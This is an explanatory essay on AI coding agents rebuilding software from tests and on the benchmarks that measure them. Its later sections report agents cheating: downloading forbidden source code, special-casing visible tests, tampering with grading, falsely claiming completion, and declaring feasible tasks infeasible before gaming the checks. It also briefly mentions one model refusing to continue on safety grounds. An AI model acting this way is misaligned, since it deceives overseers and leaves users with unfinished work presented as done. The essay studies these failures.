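The program prints -3 when compiled with GCC, because integer division in C drops the fraction. The agent's compiler has replaced the division with a faster bit shift, which rounds down, so the program prints -4. The agent has found a bug without anyone working out the right answer in advance. It can now shorten the generated program until little more than this line remains, then fix the compiler.

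Test inputs have to be well-formed enough to reach a program's later stages. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so his generator had to follow C's grammar and type rules. Two correct programs can also produce different outputs. C lets a compiler choose the order for evaluating a function's arguments, so if two arguments each print a word, the order of the words may depend on the compiler. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) describes the same problem with JavaScript engines, where people write the rules for judging differences by hand, still get false alarms, and have to repeat the work when the standard changes.

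0x4d44 used differential testing to port the encoder and decoder for Opus, an audio format, from C to Rust. Over 24 days, Claude translated functions and fuzzed them against the original for more than 100 hours, aiming for output identical to the last bit. Claude also had an official test suite. The new decoder was on average 5% faster than the original, and the encoder 2% slower.

A comparison can only reveal differences in the results it includes. Bau (2026) runs a contest in which agents port the dungeon game NetHack from C to JavaScript and earn points for drawing exactly the right text screen after each keystroke. In *Hunting Zombies*, he examines two entries that draw the same screens when a pony kills a zombie. In the original game, the pony's bite takes the zombie's last two hit points, and the pony's maximum hit points rise from 7 to 8. One entry reproduces these changes, but the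 other removes the zombie while it still has two hit points and leaves the pony unchanged.

Owen Lockwood, who ran the agent behind the accurate entry, had changed the original game and the port to record hidden facts after every keystroke, such as each monster's position and hit points. His comparison tool stopped at the first value that differed and pointed to the nearby C code, so the agent could fix the cause instead of adjusting what the screen showed. The entry scored lower than the contest's leader on the public games, but its score dropped much less on the secret ones.

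Some design decisions can't be checked against a reference. 0x4d44 also had Claude build an emulator for the Raspberry Pi Pico, a small computer, with real Picos attached for comparison. Claude could use the devices to check whether the emulator behaved correctly, but not to work out how to divide the emulator's work among processor cores. Its proposals were clumsy, and some ran slower than the simplest design. Once the developer and Claude had settled on an architecture, Claude could again work towards a measurable target.

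### Why many small tests suit many agents

A suite of separate tests also divides the work. If *n* agents each choose at random among *b* independent bugs, the average number of different bugs they work on is

*b*(1 − (1 − 1/*b*)*ⁿ*)

Sixteen agents would work on about 15 different bugs if there were 200 to choose from, about eight if there were ten, and only one if there were one. In practice, a single missing feature can make hundreds of tests fail, so agents that choose different tests may still write the same code.

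Separate tests also show each agent whether its own change worked. If the only test is an all-or-nothing goal, such as starting Linux, an agent may fix one of twenty bugs and still see the kernel crash, so it cannot easily tell whether the change helped. Carlini solved this for the kernel by comparing with GCC, and Lockwood's tool did something similar for a long game by finding the first mistake in it.

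A large suite gives this protection only if agents run all of it. In *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026), agents worked on a JavaScript engine using test262, the official conformance suite, which had 91,280 cases. In one round, agents in eight runs started with the same engine and tried to fix 1,865 failures without breaking anything that worked. Five runs were disqualified for regressions, and in all five the agents had relied on samples of the suite, which can miss a regression. The winning agent was the only one to complete a full check. It ran the check in the background because the check would have taken longer than a turn allowed.

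### What happened without the tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, measured the effect of withholding a test suite. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 a data table written for React and asked for a reusable library that did the same in Angular, another web toolkit. In six runs the agents had no access to the 222 behavioural tests, and their libraries passed 148 to 189 of them (67% to 85%). In the 11 runs where agents used the tests while working, each library passed at least 221.

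The agents without the tests still had the original table and instructions to check their work against it. They wrote their own unit tests, which missed much of what happens when a user operates the table. One considered testing in a browser but decided the unit tests were enough. A reference program evidently helps only if the agent uses it. This fits the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who got better results by telling an agent to explore the original program first.

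The tests also narrowed what the agents built. The tests ran on a demonstration page, and in seven of the 11 runs the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour into that page, leaving the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. The score was nearly perfect, but the agents with tests delivered less of a library than the agents without them.

Two other experiments removed feedback instead of tests. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) uses several agents to translate whole repositories between programming languages. Removing the agent that runs tests and diagnoses failures lowered the test results by 30.3%, more than removing any other agent. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that look for bugs in other code. They completed 40% of 300 tasks with full feedback, and substantially fewer when the harness hid their build and trial-run results.

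Visible tests can show agents what to build as well as whether their code passes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared runs with and without the tests from earlier requests, and notes that those tests reveal names and conventions that later work has to follow. Part of the benefit of visible tests in such experiments may therefore come from this extra specification.

### What passing tests leaves unmeasured

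Most suites leave some of a program unchecked. ProgramBench's generated tests run about 62% of the lines in PHP's source code, and PHP's own tests run about 65%. If an agent rebuilt PHP against either suite, mistakes in the behaviour of the code it doesn't run could go unnoticed. Features that work separately can also fail when combined, so *SpecBench* (2026) grades agents on hidden tests that combine features from the visible tests.

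Deleting untested code, as Stenström did, is safe only if the test suite covers everything that matters. His fuzzing reduced the risk of crashes, but a parser can produce the wrong tree without crashing. Comparing his parser's trees with html5ever's on the same generated pages could have exposed such errors.

Conformance tests seldom measure speed. In *swift-justhtml*, Willison (2025) lists timings on one benchmark for four parsers whose developers all used html5lib-tests. html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript port 1,035, a Swift version 1,313 and JustHTML 4,189.

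Security needs its own checks too. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has a test suite with a million assertions, but its developer, Jarred Sumner, still worried about crashes. Willison (2026) recounts in *11 posts tagged “conformance-suites”* that many of the bugs came from mistakes such as using memory the program had already released, which can also give attackers a way in. Sumner had Claude translate Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, using tokens worth about $165,000. The tests checked that behaviour stayed the same, while the Rust compiler could reject many of the memory mistakes. Seconds_0 instead counted a test as passed only if a memory-error checker found no errors.

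An oracle can also be wrong. Seconds_0 found that a program that did nothing and exited normally passed about 79% of test262, because the test runner treated a normal exit as success. He fixed this by requiring a signal that each test had reached its end. Reference programs have bugs too. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 new bugs found with the Csmith generator over three years, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Even html5lib passed only 88% of html5lib-tests when Stenström tried it, so an agent told to match html5lib exactly would have copied its mistakes.

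Good suites also take a lot of work to make, and the people who benefit from one often didn't do that work. The html5lib project started html5lib-tests, and browser developers have relied on it since. Neither Stenström's months nor Willison's $29.41 includes the work of writing those tests. McKeeman described a company's test suite as intellectual property that records years of bug fixes and can be longer than the software itself. Agents make a suite more valuable, because a competitor can use it to rebuild the product. In February 2026 the drawing library tldraw decided to move its tests to a private repository. According to Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, this was apparently a response to Cloudflare's use of AI to port the web framework Next.js to different tools in a week.

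## Benchmarks that ask agents to rebuild whole programs

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser were single projects, and people changed the harness during the work, so neither shows how often agents succeed. Benchmarks give better evidence because several models attempt the same programs under fixed limits, and the agents cannot alter the tests that grade them. Scores still vary widely between benchmarks. In May and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench.

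### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the MirrorCode benchmark with METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April as "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". The full benchmark has 25 command-line programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and compression tools.

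The agent has to rebuild one of these programs in a given language. It can run the original with any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code and has no internet access. It also gets the documentation, some of the tests, and a tool that scores its work on those tests without ending the session.

To succeed, the new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, in every test. There are several hundred to several thousand tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average, because an agent that saw them all could store the right answers in a table. Grading takes place in a separate container without the original, so the new program can't call it.

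Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* includes gotree, an evolutionary-tree toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command that edits dates. They fail under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

MirrorCode has been run under two sets of conditions, and scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other. For the paper, Epoch AI used all 25 programs, had agents write the Small and Medium ones in six languages, and set no time limit. Each attempt could use up to 1 billion tokens, except on Large programs, which had a different limit. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* gives scores of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably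 rebuilt the small programs, and none rebuilt a Large one. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

Epoch AI's leaderboard excludes the Small programs. Each model makes three attempts at each of the other 15 programs in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. An attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, more than four times as many as Carlini's sixteen agents used in two weeks.

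The leaderboard leaves out the Small programs, which can lower a score considerably. If every program counted equally, a model that rebuilt all ten Small programs and four of the others would score 56% on the full set but only 27% on the leaderboard's 15. The leaderboard's larger budget for Medium programs pushes scores up.

### ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench from 200 open-source projects. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It may write its own version in any language, and it never sees a test. Another agent with access to the source code wrote the grading tests in advance, with a median of 770 per program.

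In May 2026, nine models attempted the programs with a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps each. None passed every test for any program. Yang and colleagues also counted the programs that passed at least 95% of their tests, which they call "almost" resolved. Opus 4.7 did best, with six programs (3%). All the models did better on small utilities, such as the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

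Those scores are now out of date. In October 2026, a copy of the leaderboard on another website listed the best model with 141 of the 200 programs (70.5%) almost resolved. The company Mercor lists a highest score of 4.3% on a 100-task version of Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The two figures are compatible if Mercor counts only complete solutions. A single pass-or-fail run on 100 tasks would give a whole-number percentage, so the 4.3% is probably an average over several runs.

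### Benchmarks that start from written requirements

SWE-Marathon, Desai's benchmark, covers more kinds of work. Eight of its 20 tasks are rewrites or reproductions of existing software, such as moving Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, from Go to Rust. Five are clones of web products, five involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. Every task has a human-written reference solution, which shows that the task is possible. Most tasks let the agent run some tests as it works and keep stricter ones for final grading.

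Desai ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts in all. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. With 100 attempts per combination, a score of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because five attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at five different tasks. The newest Claude and GPT models in the comparison were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of what current models can do.

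*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an empty folder and two documents, but no original program to run. One document describes the required behaviour, including unusual cases and errors, and the other specifies the names of the functions and commands that the tests will use. The agent has two hours and never sees the tests. In October 2026, 18 combinations of model and harness each attempted 17 tasks once. The best, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, completed 15.

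The same paper describes FrontierSWE, which also has 17 tasks. Experts prepared the tasks, which are open-ended engineering and research problems with hidden grading and a 20-hour limit.

| Benchmark | What the agent works from | Tests the agent can see | Limit per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode (paper) | Original program and documentation | About two-thirds | 1 billion tokens, except on Large programs | Every test |
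| MirrorCode (leaderboard) | Original program and documentation | About two-thirds | 10 billion tokens and 7 days | Every test |
| ProgramBench (May 2026) | Original program and documentation | None | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | Every test; 95% for "almost" |
| SWE-Marathon | Written instructions | Some, on most tasks | 2 to 10 hours | The task's full grading |
| Zero2Repo | Written requirements | None | 2 hours | Every test |

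### A program that passes 99.9% of its tests

If an agent's rebuild of a backup tool passed 1,998 of 2,000 tests (99.9%), MirrorCode, Zero2Repo and ProgramBench's main measure would all count it as a failure. ProgramBench's looser measure would count it as "almost resolved", but would give the same label to a version that failed 100 tests.

Which verdict is more sensible depends on what the two failed tests check. The tool is nearly finished if they check the spacing of a rarely used report, but nobody should use it if they are the only tests that restore a backup. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a single failed test in ProgramBench can reveal a fundamental flaw.

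A strict threshold also becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows. If each test has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a program passes all *N* tests with probability 0.999ᴺ, which is 46% for 770 tests and 14% for 2,000. Real failures tend to cluster, so perfect scores are more common than this formula predicts for the same average pass rate.

Visible tests make a perfect score much more likely. With MirrorCode's average split, the agent would see 1,320 of the 2,000 tests and could keep working until they all passed. It would then have a 51% chance of passing all of the other 680. At the same error rate, it would get a perfect score almost four times as often as it would with every test hidden.

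On Zero2Repo, 134 of 306 attempts (44%) passed every test. Another 80 passed at least 95% of them, so ProgramBench's looser threshold would raise the success rate to 70%. Under that threshold, GPT-6 Astra in Codex would succeed on all 17 tasks instead of 15, and GPT-6 Sol in OpenCode, an open-source harness, would succeed on 12 instead of six.

Some attempts would fail even with a looser threshold. In Zero2Repo, 51 attempts received no complete grade, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything.

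### What the limits allow and what agents use

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which is very little for a project that would take a person weeks. One attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days, longer than the seven days allowed on the leaderboard. No model in the MirrorCode paper rebuilt a Large program, so even this much spending was presumably not enough.

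In ProgramBench's May results, the agents mostly stopped long before the limit. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program, and GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33. They had no failing tests to show that their work was incomplete, whereas an agent in MirrorCode can check its score at any time. The gotree rebuild cost about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench attempt.

This probably explains much of the gap between 56% and 0%. Program size can't explain it, because no model fully rebuilt even the smallest programs in ProgramBench, which includes one of only 212 lines.

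Higher spending did not always produce better results on ProgramBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per program, about seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but about half as many of its programs counted as "almost resolved."

Zero2Repo's two-hour limit hardly affected the best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, which took about 15 minutes per task on average, but it severely affected some others. Qwen3.8 Max completed six tasks and ran out of time on ten of the other 11, so its score partly reflects its speed. It might have completed many more in the seven days that the leaderboard allows.

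### What an agent can find out

A common objection to ProgramBench is that a user manual is not a full specification. FFmpeg handles many audio and video formats, some of which have specifications hundreds of pages long. An agent without internet access would have to remember these formats or work them out from the program's output, which might take a person years.

Yang and colleagues reply that an agent can discover any behaviour the tests expect by running the same command on the original program. They also checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option.

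The agent still has to think of the right inputs to try. Suppose a text formatter has a `--width` option. When a word is longer than the width, the original program splits it and adds a hyphen. The manual mentions the option but not this case, and an agent that tries only widths of 40 and 80 will never see it.

ProgramBench's tests probably include such cases, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code, measured which lines its tests had run, and kept adding tests for the lines they missed. The objection is therefore strong for FFmpeg and for the goal of passing every test, but much weaker for "almost" resolving a small utility. The October figure suggests that the best model can now "almost" resolve most of the programs.

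Zero2Repo leaves agents less to discover because its hidden tests check behaviour that the requirements describe. An agent that carefully implements the whole document should pass. This helps explain how agents could complete most tasks in two hours without an original to copy, although many of the tasks also come from well-known projects that the models had probably seen in training. Yang and colleagues also added mistakes to working programs to make sure that the tests caught them.

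The choice of programming language also affects scores. MirrorCode sets the language, while ProgramBench lets the agent choose, and it may choose an unsuitable one. When Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different language from the original program's, scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models.

### The same model in two harnesses

Four models attempted Zero2Repo both in their own company's harness and in OpenCode:

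| Model | Tasks completed in the company's harness | Tasks completed in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 17 (Codex) | 12 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 17 (Claude Code) | 14 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 17 (Claude Code) | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 17 (Codex) | 6 of 17 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the Zero2Repo scores that a model's name doesn't identify a result unless the harness is named too. Naming both is good practice, but the scores are weak evidence that the harness caused the differences. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once. The two GPT-6 Astra runs had different outcomes on five tasks, and the Codex run did better on four of them. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur three times in eight.

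Opus 5.5 completed more tasks in OpenCode than in Anthropic's own Claude Code, but both GPT-6 models did better in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by running different models in the same simple harness. ProgramBench used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, for all its May results. Desai ran seven models in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and also tested commercial products. Using one harness makes the models easier to compare, but it may underestimate what they can do in a harness built for long projects.

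### How fast the scores are rising

Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% under the conditions of the MirrorCode paper, The Decoder reports. Opus 4.7 scores 56%, a gain of about 26 percentage points in a year. The earlier models could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. On the same tasks, Opus 4.7 costs a third as much per attempt as Opus 4.1, while GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5.

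The rise on ProgramBench looks much faster, from 3% almost resolved in May to 70.5% in October. The threshold probably exaggerates the improvement. If half of a model's programs pass 94% of their tests and its successor brings them to 96%, the score rises by 50 percentage points. The average share of tests passed is a steadier measure. In the experiments by Hu and by Lyu and colleagues, it was about 19 points higher for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-5.5, though their set-ups differed. That is still a large gain for models released within the same year.

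The best models are already close to the maximum score on Zero2Repo. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed two tasks, passing 505 of 507 tests on one and 308 of 320 on the other. The second task, a set of navigation filters written in C, is the only one that no combination of model and coding tool completed. Yang and colleagues left Claude Fable 5.1 out of the comparison because it sometimes refused to continue on safety grounds while they were preparing the tasks. They plan to expand the benchmark to between 30 and 50 tasks and add more recent projects, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

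## What "from scratch" means

People often say that their agents wrote software "from scratch", so whether a model has seen a program before matters for single builds too. The phrase can mean six things. The agents may have started with an empty repository, used no outside libraries, or produced a program that does its whole job without calling other programs. They may also have worked without internet access or without seeing the source code of similar software. In the strongest sense, the model had never seen such code in training either.

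| Claim | Anthropic's compiler | Cursor's browser | The one-agent browser | A MirrorCode task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty repository at the start | True | False; it grew out of Lin's own project and included his JavaScript parser | Apparently true | True, apart from documentation and tests |
| No outside libraries | True; only Rust's standard library | False | True for Rust packages, but the operating system draws text and images | True |
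| No help from other programs at run time | False; GCC handles one stage of x86 Linux | No such help reported | No such help reported | True; the original is absent during grading |
| No internet access | True | Unclear | Unclear | True |
| No sight of similar source code | Probably true; the agents had GCC as a program to run | False; the repository contained a copy of the Taffy layout library | Unclear | True |
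| No such code in the training data | False | Almost certainly false | Almost certainly false | Probably false for most programs |

The first five claims depend on how someone set up the run, so good records can confirm them. The last depends on the training data, which AI companies rarely describe in detail.

Telling agents not to look up the source code does not reliably stop them. When Yang and colleagues gave four models this instruction and internet access on ProgramBench, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks as cheating. In most of the flagged tasks, the agent had looked up the original program's source code. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which program it was rebuilding and downloaded the code from GitHub. In one of the less clear cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source of some libraries stored on its machine, which five judges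 called cheating and four did not. Because agents cheated when they had internet access, the benchmark now blocks it. The benchmark also deletes copies of the original program before grading.

### How to test for memorisation

These precautions cannot remove what a model learned in training. A memorisation screen checks for signs that the model can recall a program. The simplest kind gives the model the beginning of a function and tests whether the model continues with the original text. This misses code that works the same way but is written differently, and it can flag predictable code as memorised.

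Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, dealt with both problems. They took functions from the training data of four open models and asked each model to complete them. They asked the same of a reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet trained on that data. A coding agent then ran the original function and both completions on about ten inputs. If *x* is the original, *t* the model's completion and *r* the reference model's, they counted the function as memorised in behaviour but not in text when

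*B(x, t)* ≥ 0.8, *W(x, t)* < 0.75 and *B(x, r)* < 0.8

Here *B* is the share of inputs on which two functions behave identically, and *W* measures how similar their text is. The last condition excludes functions that a model could work out without having seen them.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. A program the size of gotree, with 16,000 lines, might have 640 functions of 25 lines each, so a model that recalled 3.4% of them would recall only about 22. The best current models may recall much more, though, because the larger of two related models in the study memorised more than the smaller one. Memorisation was also associated with training data that contained many variants of the same logic, and training data probably contains many variants of the logic in compilers.

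Other screens look at what agents do during a task. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt AI tools for biology from a paper or only its abstract. An AI judge searched the transcripts of 72 attempts for details that the agents could not have found in the material they received. It found clear evidence of recall in seven attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24, 17 involved the same tool, PMPNN. *ReproBAIT* also measured how much of the agents' code matched the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. The average reached 6.3% for Claude Opus 5 on PMPNN when the model had only the abstract, but no measured attempt at another tool, RFD3, exceeded 0.3%. A low average across a benchmark can therefore hide greater recall of one program.

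A third approach changes the task so that recall no longer helps. *Reveree* (2026) tested agents on hacking puzzles whose answer is a secret string. Models could give some of the answers in one public collection from the puzzle descriptions alone, but showed little recall of another. When the experimenters renamed or reworded the puzzles, the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before, so recall was not the main reason for their success.

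### What MirrorCode found

MirrorCode's programs are open source, and Epoch AI says that models have probably seen their original code. Agents rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI's screen found no evidence of memorisation, and failed to rebuild some for which it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

That contribution could still be large. Suppose ten programs show evidence of memorisation and ten do not, and an agent rebuilds seven of the first ten and four of the second. This fits the pattern Epoch AI describes, because the agent succeeded four times without detectable recall and failed three times despite it. But its success rate is 30 percentage points higher on the programs that show evidence of memorisation. Measuring the effect of recall would require the success rates for both groups, adjusted for program difficulty.

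Comparing MirrorCode scores in Go and the much rarer Ada can also help show whether a model is reciting memorised code. Gotree was originally written in Go, so a model that had memorised its source code could reproduce it directly in Go but would have to translate it into Ada. Similar scores in the two languages would suggest that the model was not merely reciting. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Epoch AI's finding that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400.

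Similar scores would not rule out recall, because a model can remember how a program works and write it in another language. A lower score in Ada would not prove recall either, since the model may be worse at Ada. Yang and colleagues' mixed results from barring agents from using the original program's language are hard to interpret for the same reason. The rule also pushed many agents towards Python, whose share of the solutions rose from 36% to 51%.

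The structure of the rebuilt programs is better evidence against word-for-word copying. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The agents also wrote far fewer functions. The agents may still have remembered algorithms or file formats, which they could use in code with almost any structure.

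### Known designs and unseen programs

Carlini's compiler shows how hard it is to separate knowledge of a design from recall of its code. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes an initial suspicion that the well-organised code came from existing compilers, but a search for some of the compiler's comments elsewhere found no matches. Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, recognised several LLVM concepts in the new compiler, including Mem2Reg, a step that moves variables out of memory. He concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. A search for matching comments would miss such a translation. Shared names and concepts show that the model knew LLVM's design, but they are weaker evidence that it translated particular code.

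A model could know these designs even if its developer had removed LLVM and GCC from the training data, since the same ideas appear in textbooks, lectures and smaller compilers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for training data that has the same meaning as a test question but different wording. None of the memorisation screens described here can rule out help from such material.

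Lattner does not think this diminishes the achievement. He called criticism of the compiler for drawing on earlier work "ridiculous", because he had learned from GCC when he built Clang. Human engineers also study textbooks and reuse known designs, and nobody expects them to reinvent parsing to prove they can write a compiler. Someone who needs a compiler has little reason to care whether its design is original.

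The distinction matters more for predicting what agents can do with unfamiliar software. Lattner saw "nothing novel" in the compiler, and thinks inventing a new design is harder for AI because there are no tests for an idea that does not exist yet. Rein and the other developers of MirrorCode expect the abilities it measures to carry over to code a model has never seen.

An experimenter could test this by pairing each public program with a private or newly written one of similar size and difficulty, and giving both to the same model in the same harness. The difference in success rates would estimate how much exposure to the public code helped. *Learned or Memorized* (Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap, between inputs that a model has probably seen and those it has not, to measure "memorization advantage".

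Epoch AI has kept three of MirrorCode's 25 targets private, which prevents later models from training on the tasks and their tests. Those models may still have trained on a program's source code if it is already public. An easier option is to change a familiar program's commands, rules and output. An agent relying on memory would then tend to reproduce the old behaviour.

A new program can still have a familiar design. Huntley's Cursed language, for example, borrowed from Go. Testing an agent's design ability would require a language whose rules don't suit the usual compiler structure.

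### The clean-room question

A clean-room implementation is a traditional way to copy what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes the new program from that specification without reading the original's source. In the 1992 US case *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the court held that a rewrite made this way did not infringe copyright. Before comparing the two programs, the court excluded elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints.

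Carlini called his compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. The agents couldn't look up outside code during the run, but the model had already learned from existing compilers. A traditional clean-room project uses separate teams to study the existing code and write the new code, whereas Claude had done both.

The most prominent dispute over such a rewrite began in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. The current maintainer, Blanchard, rewrote the library with Claude in five days and released it under the much more permissive MIT licence. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence,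 because Blanchard knew the old code well and the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation.

Blanchard admits that the process only approximated a clean room. He began with an empty repository and told Claude not to use the old code. But when he later asked Claude to describe the old library from memory, it gave the overall design in detail, though it left out several components and invented names for others. During the rewrite, he directed it to some old files that he had mostly or entirely written himself. Later, Claude's subagents read a 567-line file from the old version without being told to. Blanchard had written 510 of those lines, and the new detection engine was already finished by then.

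In his defence, Blanchard argues that copyright depends on what the new program contains, not on how it was made. The old library ran many detectors in parallel, while the new one passes text through 12 stages in sequence. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting, found an average similarity of 0.04% between the two and a maximum of 1.30%. The average means little because the previous version included about 283,000 lines of generated data. Compared with its own predecessor, that version had an average similarity of only 3.3% and a maximum of 80%, even though its detection code had carried over unchanged. The new version's maximum of 1.30% is therefore more informative than its average.

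Even a low maximum similarity score cannot prove independence. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code of six copyleft Python projects and had them redesign each project. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of those also passed the behavioural tests. In seven of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical runs produced scores both above and below 25%. Chardet's score is lower than nearly all of the rewrites' scores, but Corbet points out that translating the library into Lisp would also produce a low score, and most people would still call the result a derived work.

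Similarity cannot prove copying either. Moumoula and colleagues wrote independent versions of the six programs, and these often shared as many libraries and distinctive details with the originals as the agents' rewrites did. Many of those details evidently follow from the task. Blanchard makes the same argument about chardet, noting that other encoding detectors use techniques similar to his.

It is still legally unclear whether Blanchard could change the licence. He knew of no court that had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite. A US appeals court has since upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub. But Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not given proper notice of their argument about AI inputs, so the ruling does not settle whether a rewrite by a model trained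 on the original infringes copyright.

Critics worry that if such rewrites are legal, anyone can use AI to remove a licence they dislike. Blanchard considers the concern legitimate but says AI has only made an old practice easier. The GNU project, for example, reimplemented Unix, and many of its contributors had seen the original code.

The practice has also reached commercial software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of seven free programs modelled on Adobe's. A developer reportedly built them with help from Claude Opus 5.5. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations, based on public specifications and observation of how Adobe's programs behave. That claim is more plausible than it would be for chardet, because Adobe keeps its current products' source code private, so Claude has probably not seen it. But Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project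 yet knows how much of the code Claude wrote.

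## Special-cased tests and false claims of completion

An agent can fail at a build and still leave something that looks finished. Suppose an agent has to write a spreadsheet program and can see 200 tests. It could go wrong in four ways.

- It fits its code to the visible tests, so the formulas in those tests work and many others do not.
- It tampers with the check or avoids it, for example by passing the work to an existing program that the task forbids. (Carlini's compiler also gives one stage to GCC, but he disclosed this.)
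- It stops early and reports success, as Cursor's first browser agent did.
- It declares the task impossible, although it is feasible.

Researchers call the first two reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving the goal behind it.

An agent that wrongly decides a task is infeasible can go on to game the grading. Desai lists claims of infeasibility among the common causes of failure on SWE-Marathon, where every task is known to be possible. In one run, an agent rewriting Kubernetes decided after about 25 steps that the honest work was infeasible, then tried to get around the grading. Desai gives no separate count of agents that gave up this way, but refusals after a brief look and premature submissions together made up 40 of the 526 failures that the benchmark's analysis could attribute to the agent.

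When a task really is blocked, agents make the opposite mistake and keep working. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to see that it did, but 34.0% of the runs still continued until the budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%. A rule that an agent must never give up would therefore keep agents from stopping too early but encourage them to continue when they are blocked.

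### Why long unattended runs invite shortcuts

A long run gives an agent more time to look for a shortcut. Some attempts to find one on SWE-Marathon took 30 to 40 steps or more. Large projects also need more elaborate tests and build tools, which give the agent more places to interfere.

Runs with an attempted exploit also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. This saving alone does not explain why agents cheat, because agents do not pay for their tokens and SWE-Marathon's agents did not know their time limit.

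Agents may overclaim because training has rewarded the appearance of success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) that a grader who sees only a convincing report cannot tell whether the work was finished. Harder tasks take more effort to finish, but claiming to have finished them still takes little. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits a finding they cite from METR that cheating is concentrated in the hardest tasks.

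Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real sessions in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of agent time. In an unattended build, nobody is there to challenge a false claim. If the build uses a restart loop, the next session may read the claim in the progress file and base its work on it.

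### SWE-Marathon's audit of 1,300 runs

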